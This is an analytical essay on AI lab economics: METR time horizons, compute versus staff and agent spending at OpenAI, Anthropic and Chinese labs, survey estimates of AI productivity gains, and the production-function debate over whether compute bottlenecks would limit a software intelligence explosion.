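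This result looks much better for agents than the speedrun, but the two are compatible. The November tests used newer models and compared agents with different people on different work. The people METR usually times are new to each task, while the leading speedrun contributors had worked on one program for months. That program had also been through 77 rounds of improvement, while a typical benchmark task starts with easier gains still available. If the apple-picking model is roughly right, agents should do well on fresh problems with modest budgets and poorly on programs that experts have already spent a long time improving.

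A lab does both kinds of work. The November results are the better guide to new code, new analyses and tools that nobody has had time to optimize. The speedrun is closer to the main training method, where many skilled people have already made the obvious improvements. Neither result shows how the latest models would do there.

The November report also found clear weaknesses outside tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like making a program faster, because the researcher may not find out for months whether the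 choice was good.

### How reliable the time horizons are

Two recent analyses suggest that the growth in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But people differ widely in speed, and if METR's testers were faster or slower than average by a typical amount, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The true value of the 27-hour estimate would then be about 12 or 62 hours.

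METR also averages only the attempts in which people succeeded. Counting their failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times understate the difficulty of tasks that some people never finish. The trend itself could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

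The other analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of task length don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by early 2025, so its small differences in difficulty can't explain the growth in their time horizons since then.

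Even an accurate time horizon isn't directly comparable to an expenditure horizon, because METR measures time horizons with little regard for cost. At $150 an hour, Opus 4.8's $3,300 expenditure horizon would pay for 22 hours of human work, which is close to a 27-hour time horizon, but the two figures measure different things. The expenditure horizon will also stop being useful if agents become better value than humans at every budget, because their curves will no longer cross. METR suggests the cost ratio would still be useful then.

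### People working with agents

All these experiments compare agents with people, but researchers at AI companies use agents as assistants. A person who knows when to hand a task to an agent should do better than either could alone, and METR sketches a curve for such teams that lies above the curves for agents and humans. Real teams may fall short of it, because Becker and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier METR experiment that people could do worse with AI help than without it.

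METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November 30, is a first step toward measuring teams of humans and AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

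Everyone in the comparison had an AI assistant, so it measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not how much faster people are with AI than without it. It also counts human hours instead of total cost. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, and an agent with 32 chips in the speedrun could spend that much on experiments in a few hours.

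## Company accounts: spending on researchers, experiments and agents

AI companies already run the mixed teams of people and agents that METR has begun to test, and some have published parts of their accounts. But no leading lab reports what it spends on researchers, experiments and agents in the same period, so outsiders can only roughly estimate the split from the published figures. Cunningham and colleagues list this split among the biggest unknowns in the field.

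### OpenAI's computing bill in 2024

Epoch AI estimated by subtraction that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It started with press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for research compute. It set inference aside, estimated the cost of the final training runs for released models, and counted the rest as other research.

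The $1 billion is one year's share of a research compute cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its books. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the amount spent in 2024 at $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training brings the total for research and development (R&D) to $5 billion. Epoch AI combined the two lines because it didn't know how OpenAI separates training from research.

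GPT-4.5 probably had the most expensive final run. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which puts the cost at roughly $390 million. All final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion.

Final runs' share of the total changes little with the accounting assumption. It was about 8% if OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, and 12.5% with the unadjusted $1 billion.

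The assumption matters more for comparing spending on compute with spending on people. According to press reports, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. Research compute cost about 1.4 times as much if it came to $1 billion, and about seven times as much if it came to $5 billion. The $5 billion figure is better for research as a whole, because the $1 billion omits the training line and probably half of the research line. The true ratio of compute spending to researchers' pay is higher if the $700 million covers all employees, and lower if it leaves out stock, which can be a large part of pay at AI companies.

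The label "experiments" is also loose, because the 90% includes generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released, as well as trial runs. Repeating the subtraction for 2026 would put research agents in the same category, so a rising "experiments" share could simply mean more agents.

The investor documents date from September 2024 and rely on projections for the last few months of the year. Epoch AI thinks the totals are about right, since they fit OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion and its reported losses.

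### Computing and staff at other companies

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the disclosures to repeat the calculation. They estimated the cost of each final run with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

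Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. At 25% utilization, a run of 10^24 operations on the assumed chips takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Final training runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because Denain and Wu couldn't also remove the research behind Hailuo from the total.

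A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. All three figures are shares of spending, and experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the money. This is because failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

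Epoch AI has also collected staff costs for three companies. The table adds the 2024 figures for OpenAI.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute per dollar of staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $0.7 billion | $7 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At least $1.40 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $3 |
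| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $2.50 |

Anthropic's $2.9 billion covers staff and all its other costs, so its ratio is a minimum. The figure comes from projections reported in the press. The Chinese figures come from public filings, but MiniMax's nine-month compute figure is slightly higher than the twelve-month figure that Denain and Wu used, so the definitions probably differ. Still, every company in the table spent more on research computing than on its entire staff. None reported how much of that computing ran agents.

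### What a researcher spends on agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent's running time each) for every workday of human labor. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked.

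"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most, but not all, agent use.

A day of human work costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun. The median researcher's agents cost half a day's pay, and the agents of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost almost six days' pay. But top AI researchers can earn far more than $150 an hour. A researcher who costs a lab $1 million a year costs about $4,300 per working day, seven times the median spending on agents.

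API prices also include a profit margin that OpenAI doesn't pay when it uses its own models. Epoch AI calculated a margin of about 50% from OpenAI's 2024 figures. If that still holds, $600 of tokens costs the company about $300 to produce. The full $600 is the better measure when chips are scarce, because OpenAI could have sold those tokens to a customer.

OpenAI hasn't published the average spending needed to calculate the cost of an agent-workday. Dividing $600 by 3.1 to get about $190 would mix two different measures, because the $600 is for the median researcher and the 3.1 is an average over the whole organization. A few people who run dozens of agents raise the average a lot without moving the median.

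The two percentiles do set a minimum. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths use at least $600, the average is at least:

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940

An agent-workday then costs at least $300, and probably much more. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, a common shape for lopsided quantities such as incomes, average spending is about $3,800 a day and an agent-workday costs about $1,200, the same as the assumed cost of a human workday. This second estimate depends on how much the heaviest users spend, which the percentiles don't show.

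Even an exact cost per agent-workday would not give a cost ratio, because an agent-workday measures running time, not work done. An agent might finish a day's worth of human work in an hour, or spend eight hours pursuing a mistake. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 agent-workdays as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI's data don't support that reading.

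### A hundredfold increase from an unknown level

In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a new family of models, reported that the share of research compute used for "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share at the start or end of that period.

A hundredfold increase in agents' share of research chips means that the share started at 1% or less. If it rose from 0.01% to 1%, agents have taken almost nothing from experiments and training, but if it rose from 0.5% to 50%, they have taken half of the chips. The increase alone therefore doesn't show whether agents are crowding out experiments.

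A rough calculation supports the lower end. If OpenAI's research organization has 2,000 people who each use an average of $3,800 of agent inference per day, 250 days a year, the total is $1.9 billion a year at API prices. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and in 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference for its products. If that split still holds, agents would use about 8% of a $25 billion R&D compute budget, or 4% after removing a 50% profit margin. With the minimum average of $940 per day, they would use 1% to 2%.

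The headcount is a guess, and doubling it would double the share. The calculation also omits any agents missing from OpenAI's usage figures. But spending on agents would have to be several times higher than this estimate to take up half of the lab's research compute.

OpenAI's announcement also says that internal use of agent tokens grew only about 22-fold over the same six months, whereas inference compute for coding grew at least 100-fold if total research compute didn't shrink. Researchers may have moved to larger models that need more compute per token. Or the token figure may cover the whole company, with slower growth in departments such as sales and finance. OpenAI has reported a similar difference for its coding agent, Codex. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use among active users rose 56-fold in research but only 13-fold in the legal department.

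### What the spending seems to buy

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew a lot. Researchers also ask colleagues for technical help less often. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

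The agents still need supervision. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. (Kahn's article treated those hours as the agents' running time.) Very little of the agents' output went toward high-level planning.

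Anthropic has published more about results than about spending. Its report *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Coding is also only part of the job, and Anthropic has already found that code review has become a bottleneck.

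In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people on its research teams about their overall output. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) got lower numbers when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked about speed and value separately, since a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need to hire as replacements. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

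Part of the difference from Anthropic's result may be real, since Anthropic's staff had early access to a stronger model. Anthropic also asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should reduce the dashboard problem. But both surveys rely on people guessing how they would have done without AI, and people are bad at this. In METR's experiment with software developers in early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points.

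Other details of METR's survey also suggest that its answers are too high. METR got responses from only about 2% of the people it emailed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two of the value questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

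Experiments, by contrast, now probably underestimate how much AI speeds up developers. In a later study by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks its measured speedup is probably a lower bound. For an upper bound, METR (2026) analyzed transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January. They saved time by a factor of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they did with Claude Code, but METR believes their overall productivity gain was substantially lower.

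The most believable estimate for technical workers in early 2026 is a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and researchers at leading labs may have gained more. All of these measurements predate OpenAI's August figures, and nobody has published a comparable estimate of what a researcher gains from $600 a day.

A researcher who costs $1,200 a day and uses $600 of agents a day at API prices has to become 1.5 times as productive for the agents to pay for themselves. If the agents cost $7,000 a day, the researcher has to become almost seven times as productive. For a researcher who costs $4,300 a day, the same two levels of agent spending require only 1.1 and 2.6 times the productivity. Heavy use of agents therefore makes most sense for the most expensive researchers, if they have enough chips to run the experiments that their agents propose.

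Anthropic also gives one direct comparison of agents and people on research, using the problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor (0%) and the strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

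Two 40-hour weeks of researcher time at $150 an hour cost $12,000, so the agents achieved four times as much for 1.5 times the money, not counting the researchers' compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic releases. The problem was new and had a clear score, and the apple-picking model predicts that agents will do best on problems like this.

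Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So agents look useful for catching a researcher's mistakes, but a lab that let them make every decision would lose many good choices.

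### Chips for agents and experiments

If agents are worth the money, labs will want to run many more of them and will need chips to do it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold per year, down from about 6-fold in 2023.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, largely because of newer chips. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. The estimate covers all the world's AI chips, most of which never run a lab's research agents.

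A single lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply if the lab takes a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, compared with 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic. The margins of error are wide enough that DeepMind may have been ahead. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers' own models, so these developers could outbid other users for a while. After that, they can't keep growing at the same pace unless the world builds chips and data centers faster.

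Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that renting an H100 costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At $2 an hour, the median OpenAI researcher's $600 a day would rent 12 chips around the clock. In METR's speedrun test, 32 chips for five full days would cost about $7,700 of the $10,000 budget at that rate, which fits METR's finding that experiments made up most of the cost.

Labs that need chips quickly pay more. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed compute bought on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute from its multi-year deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts those purchases at $5 billion. That is about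 half of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. The $9.9 billion includes the compute used to serve customers as well as research.

When a lab buys extra computing like this, one more agent or experiment costs the short-term price, which is higher than the average in the lab's accounts. The lab doesn't necessarily pass that higher price on to customers. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, even as its extra computing became more expensive. A falling API price is therefore weak evidence that a lab's own agents are getting cheaper to run.

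Anthropic expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and most of its $895 billion in spending commitments is for compute and infrastructure. The switch will take time, because a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, Epoch AI estimates.

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that labs can readily find other uses for their chips. The company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

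## Dividing computing power between experiments and agents

When a lab can quickly find other work for any chip, as OpenAI did that August, the opportunity cost of running an agent is whatever the other work would have produced. This can be well above or below the agent's API price, depending on how useful another experiment would be compared with another agent.

### What a chip is worth inside a lab

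If a lab charges customers $45 for an agent job and half of that is profit margin, the job costs the lab about $22.50, enough to rent a chip for roughly 11 hours at $2 an hour. Running the same job for its own research costs the lab little more than electricity if the chip would otherwise sit idle, but $45 in lost sales if customers are waiting. If researchers want those 11 hours for an experiment that the lab values at $100, the agent has to produce at least $100 worth of research to be worth running.

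A well-run lab moves chips to the use where another hour of chip time is worth most. Extra agents add less as untested ideas pile up, and extra experiments add less when nobody has had time to think about what to test. The lab should stop moving chips when another hour is worth the same for agents, experiments and sales to customers. The API price is a good guide to that value only if the lab could sell the extra tokens without cutting its prices.

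### How the best split changes when agents improve

Economists often describe a choice between two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here Y is research output, E is experimental compute, L is agent labor and γ is the weight on experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles output. When the elasticity σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and adding labor to a fixed amount of experimental compute raises output only up to a ceiling. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = E^γ × L^(1 − γ), and there is no ceiling. This version leaves out human researchers.

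Suppose a lab with a fixed stock of chips gives a share x to agents and the rest to experiments, with equal weights on the two inputs. Each chip that runs agents produces a units of labor. The last chip adds the same amount in both uses when:

a^ρ × x^(ρ − 1) = (1 − x)^(ρ − 1)

Solving for the split gives:

x / (1 − x) = a^(σ − 1)

At a = 1, the lab divides its chips evenly. The table shows what happens when agents become more efficient and the lab adjusts the split. It gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

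| σ | Agents' share of chips, agents 10 times as efficient | Output, agents 10 times as efficient | Output, agents 1,000 times as efficient | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 33% | 2.6 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 91% | 5.5 | 500 | None |

At σ = 0.5, the lab moves chips from agents to experiments when agents improve. The agents then do 4.8 times as much work on less than half as many chips, and experiments get 1.5 times as many chips. If the lab had kept the even split, output would have risen by a factor of only 1.8. At σ = 1, the even split stays best, and output rises by a factor of the square root of ten. When σ is above 1, the lab moves chips toward agents.

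The ceiling of 4 at σ = 0.5 comes from two doublings of output. Agents that took almost no computing power to run could at most double output if the compute for experiments stayed the same. They would also let the lab give nearly all its chips to experiments, which would double output again.

The value of σ makes little difference at first. A tenfold gain in agents' efficiency raises output 2.3 times at σ = 0.5 and 3.2 times at σ = 1, but a thousandfold gain raises it 3.8 times and 32 times, respectively. A lab that gets a substantial speedup from its first good agents therefore can't tell whether it is close to a ceiling.

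Better agents also make chips more valuable. At σ = 1, each chip yields 3.2 times as much research after the tenfold improvement, so an agent job that needs a tenth as many chips still displaces about a third as much research as before.

OpenAI reported that agents' share of its research compute grew 100-fold in six months. This could have happened with σ above or below 1, because the agents had also become able to do more kinds of work. That raises the weight on labor, which can increase agents' share of chips even when σ is below 1.

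### Why an input's share of spending equals its elasticity

The weights in the production function matter as much as σ, and we can estimate them from a lab's budget. Suppose a lab spends $60 million on experiments and $40 million on labor, and the last dollar buys the same amount of research in either. If the lab buys 1% more of both, it spends another $1 million and gets 1% more research. Experiments receive $600,000 of that $1 million, so they account for 60% of the added research. Buying 1% more experiments alone would therefore produce about 0.6% more research, which means the elasticity of research with respect to experiments is 0.6, the same as their share of spending.

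Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. A lab that minimizes the cost of a given amount of research buys each input i until its price p is proportional to what one more unit adds:

p_i = μ × ∂Y/∂X_i

Here X is the quantity of the input and μ is the same for all inputs. Multiplying both sides by X_i gives spending on the input, and dividing by total spending gives its share:

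share_i = (∂Y/∂X_i × X_i) / Σ_j (∂Y/∂X_j × X_j) = (∂Y/∂X_i) × (X_i / Y)

The last step uses constant returns to scale, under which the sum in the denominator equals Y. The expression on the right is the elasticity.

The result fails if the lab doesn't minimize costs, perhaps because it hires out of habit or misjudges what experiments are worth. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are still informative then, because they reflect what the lab believes about each input. A chip shortage causes a different error. Suppose the lab in the example pays $2 an hour for chips and can't get more at that price, but another hour would be worth $4 to it. Its experiments are then worth $120 million at the margin, and their elasticity is 0.75 instead of 0.6.

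Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the spending rule to OpenAI's 2024 budget. With $700 million in salaries and $1 billion in research compute, compute was 59% of the total. Including stock compensation, counting only research staff, and using a broader set of research costs raised the share to about 75%, and they settled on 67%. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on experiments that year, which would make the share 87% with the same salaries.

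If σ = 1 and experimental compute is fixed, ten times as much labor multiplies research output by 2.6 when compute's share of spending is 59%, but by only 1.4 when it is 87%. Spending shares alone can predict only the effects of small changes to a lab's current mix of inputs. How much research the lab would get from a thousand times as much labor depends on σ.

### Two estimates of σ for AI labs

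To estimate σ, researchers need to see how labs respond when relative prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first equation follows from the same cost-minimizing condition:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

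They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. At that value, if compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a lab uses six times as much of it per employee, so it spends three times as much on compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu's second equation counts experiments instead of raw compute. As a lab's largest models grow, the tests that show whether an idea works at full scale may need to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided a lab's research compute by its training compute, then multiplied by a constant for how well small tests predict large ones, to get the number of near-frontier experiments the lab could run. If a lab can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many as if it needed full-size ones. The constant doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays fixed.

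With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more labor is useless without more experiments.

The estimates differ because compute got cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Labs bought so much more compute as it got cheaper that its share of their spending grew, which suggests that compute can replace researchers. The share they spent on near-frontier experiments also grew as those got more expensive, which suggests that researchers can't replace the experiments.

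Random error doesn't explain the disagreement. After Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in their data, the standard errors were 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second, so the first was still above 1 and the second below 1 at the usual 95% confidence level. The pattern also held when they dropped some years or measured wages differently.

The data are weak, though, because the study has no direct series for research compute. Whitfill and Wu took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates and assumed that research compute was always a third of it, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's later breakdown suggests that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs that year. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the estimates, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. But if the ratio changed over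 the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

The assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments for every lab in every year and puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The −0.10 therefore reflects how staff numbers moved with wages and chip prices, and contains no separate information about research compute.

The other inputs also involve guesswork. The staff counts include people who don't do research. Financial statements gave wages for DeepMind through 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and the authors filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and similar sources. They also guessed which chips each lab used each year. Labs' own plans may have pushed up wages, which would make prices partly a result of the choices they are supposed to explain.

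Whitfill and Wu see a case for each equation. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, still describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. They say it depends on whether experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, and nobody outside the labs has the data to settle that.

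### The argument from manufacturing

Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing at about 0.7. Researchers applied this figure to AI labs before there was an estimate for the labs themselves. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that if AI research is similar, self-sustaining acceleration would die out before software became ten times as efficient, and labs would then have to wait for more chips.

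Epoch AI gave two other reasons to expect a bottleneck. Experimental compute and software efficiency had both been growing three- to fourfold per year, faster than in other software fields, which suggests that software progress depends on experiments. Better programming tools had also automated much of the coding in research over several decades without dramatically accelerating it. However, Epoch AI cautioned that the evidence was poor and that σ in AI research might be 1 or higher.

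In the production function, these elasticities limit the speed of progress. If labor and experimental compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, even unlimited labor can raise output by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | 100,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
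| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

A thousandfold increase in labor is plausible. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level agents cost about as much to run as today's systems.

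The ceilings limit the speed of research, not the total progress it can make. At 5.7 times the current pace, a lab would make a year's worth of progress in about nine weeks. It couldn't sustain that pace, because in practice new ideas get harder to find.

The journal version of the same paper, Oberfield and Raval (2021), supports the skeptics more strongly. It puts the elasticity in manufacturing at 0.5 to 0.7, which implies a ceiling between 2 and 5. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for substitution between research tasks and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. He took the 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, so it isn't independent evidence about AI labs.

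### Davidson's replies and their weak points

Tom Davidson, who developed the 2023 takeoff model, responded to the manufacturing argument in what he called a rough research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). He thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would make the maximum speed-up in progress at least 32-fold.

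Some of Davidson's replies concern the estimates of ρ borrowed from economics. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, but the argument applies these estimates to changes of many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies find new methods that suit the inputs they have, and the economy as a whole behaves more as if ρ were 0. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of decades. That is possible, but a lab may need experiments to find out which new methods work, and those experiments would use the scarce chips.

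Factory data also come from comparing different numbers of workers, while AI agents could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times, already slightly above the ceiling for ρ = −0.4. If that guess is roughly right, the manufacturing figure is too pessimistic, but eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence.

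His most important reply is that a lab can run more experiments on the same number of chips if its algorithms improve. If training a model of given ability takes a tenth of the computing power it used to, the lab can run ten times as many experiments on models of that ability. If agents also become ten times as efficient, both inputs to research rise tenfold, so experiments are no longer a bottleneck and output also rises tenfold, whatever the value of σ.

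This reply works only if the same improvements help both agents and experiments. Agents use inference compute, while many experiments are training runs, so software that generates text with less compute may not help the experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had already warned that software progress might not substantially reduce the compute that experiments need. The reply also fails if useful experiments must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. Better algorithms then improve the small runs and the large one equally, and the lab can run no more experiments than before.

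Davidson doubts that experiments need to be so large. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. But the labs that make most of the progress have bought a growing share of the chips, so a worldwide count is a poor guide to how many experiments they can run. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's 2024 experiments cost as much as more than 1,000 runs at 1% of the size of its largest run. Its researchers could afford many near-frontier tests, so their progress doesn't show what would happen without such tests.

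There is better evidence that small tests can be enough. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve those predictions. But some ideas that help small models may fail in large ones, and a lab would find this out only by paying for a large run.

Davidson also argues that not every kind of research has to escape the bottleneck. A lab could improve the software around a model, generate better training data or design more informative experiments, and concentrate on whichever approach makes the best use of abundant labor. Manufacturers can similarly shift production between plants that rely more on machines and plants that rely more on workers. Oberfield and Raval's elasticity includes these shifts and is still below 1. AI labs may have more options than factories do, but that doesn't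 guarantee an elasticity of 1.

His preferred range for ρ rests largely on his judgment of the maximum speed. After thinking through what unlimited researchers could do and talking to people in the field, he considers a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Unlimited researchers could, for example, stop unpromising runs early and optimize every piece of software the lab uses. He acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low maximum.

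Davidson concludes that compute bottlenecks probably wouldn't matter much until labor had grown by several orders of magnitude, but the table suggests they would matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labor, research goes 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2.

The ceilings also depend on Davidson's assumption that compute and labor start with equal weights. If compute's share is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. Even at ρ = 0, where Davidson sees no hard bottleneck, Ho and Whitfill calculate that fixed compute would cut the returns to research by two-thirds. On their central estimates, that would be enough to prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

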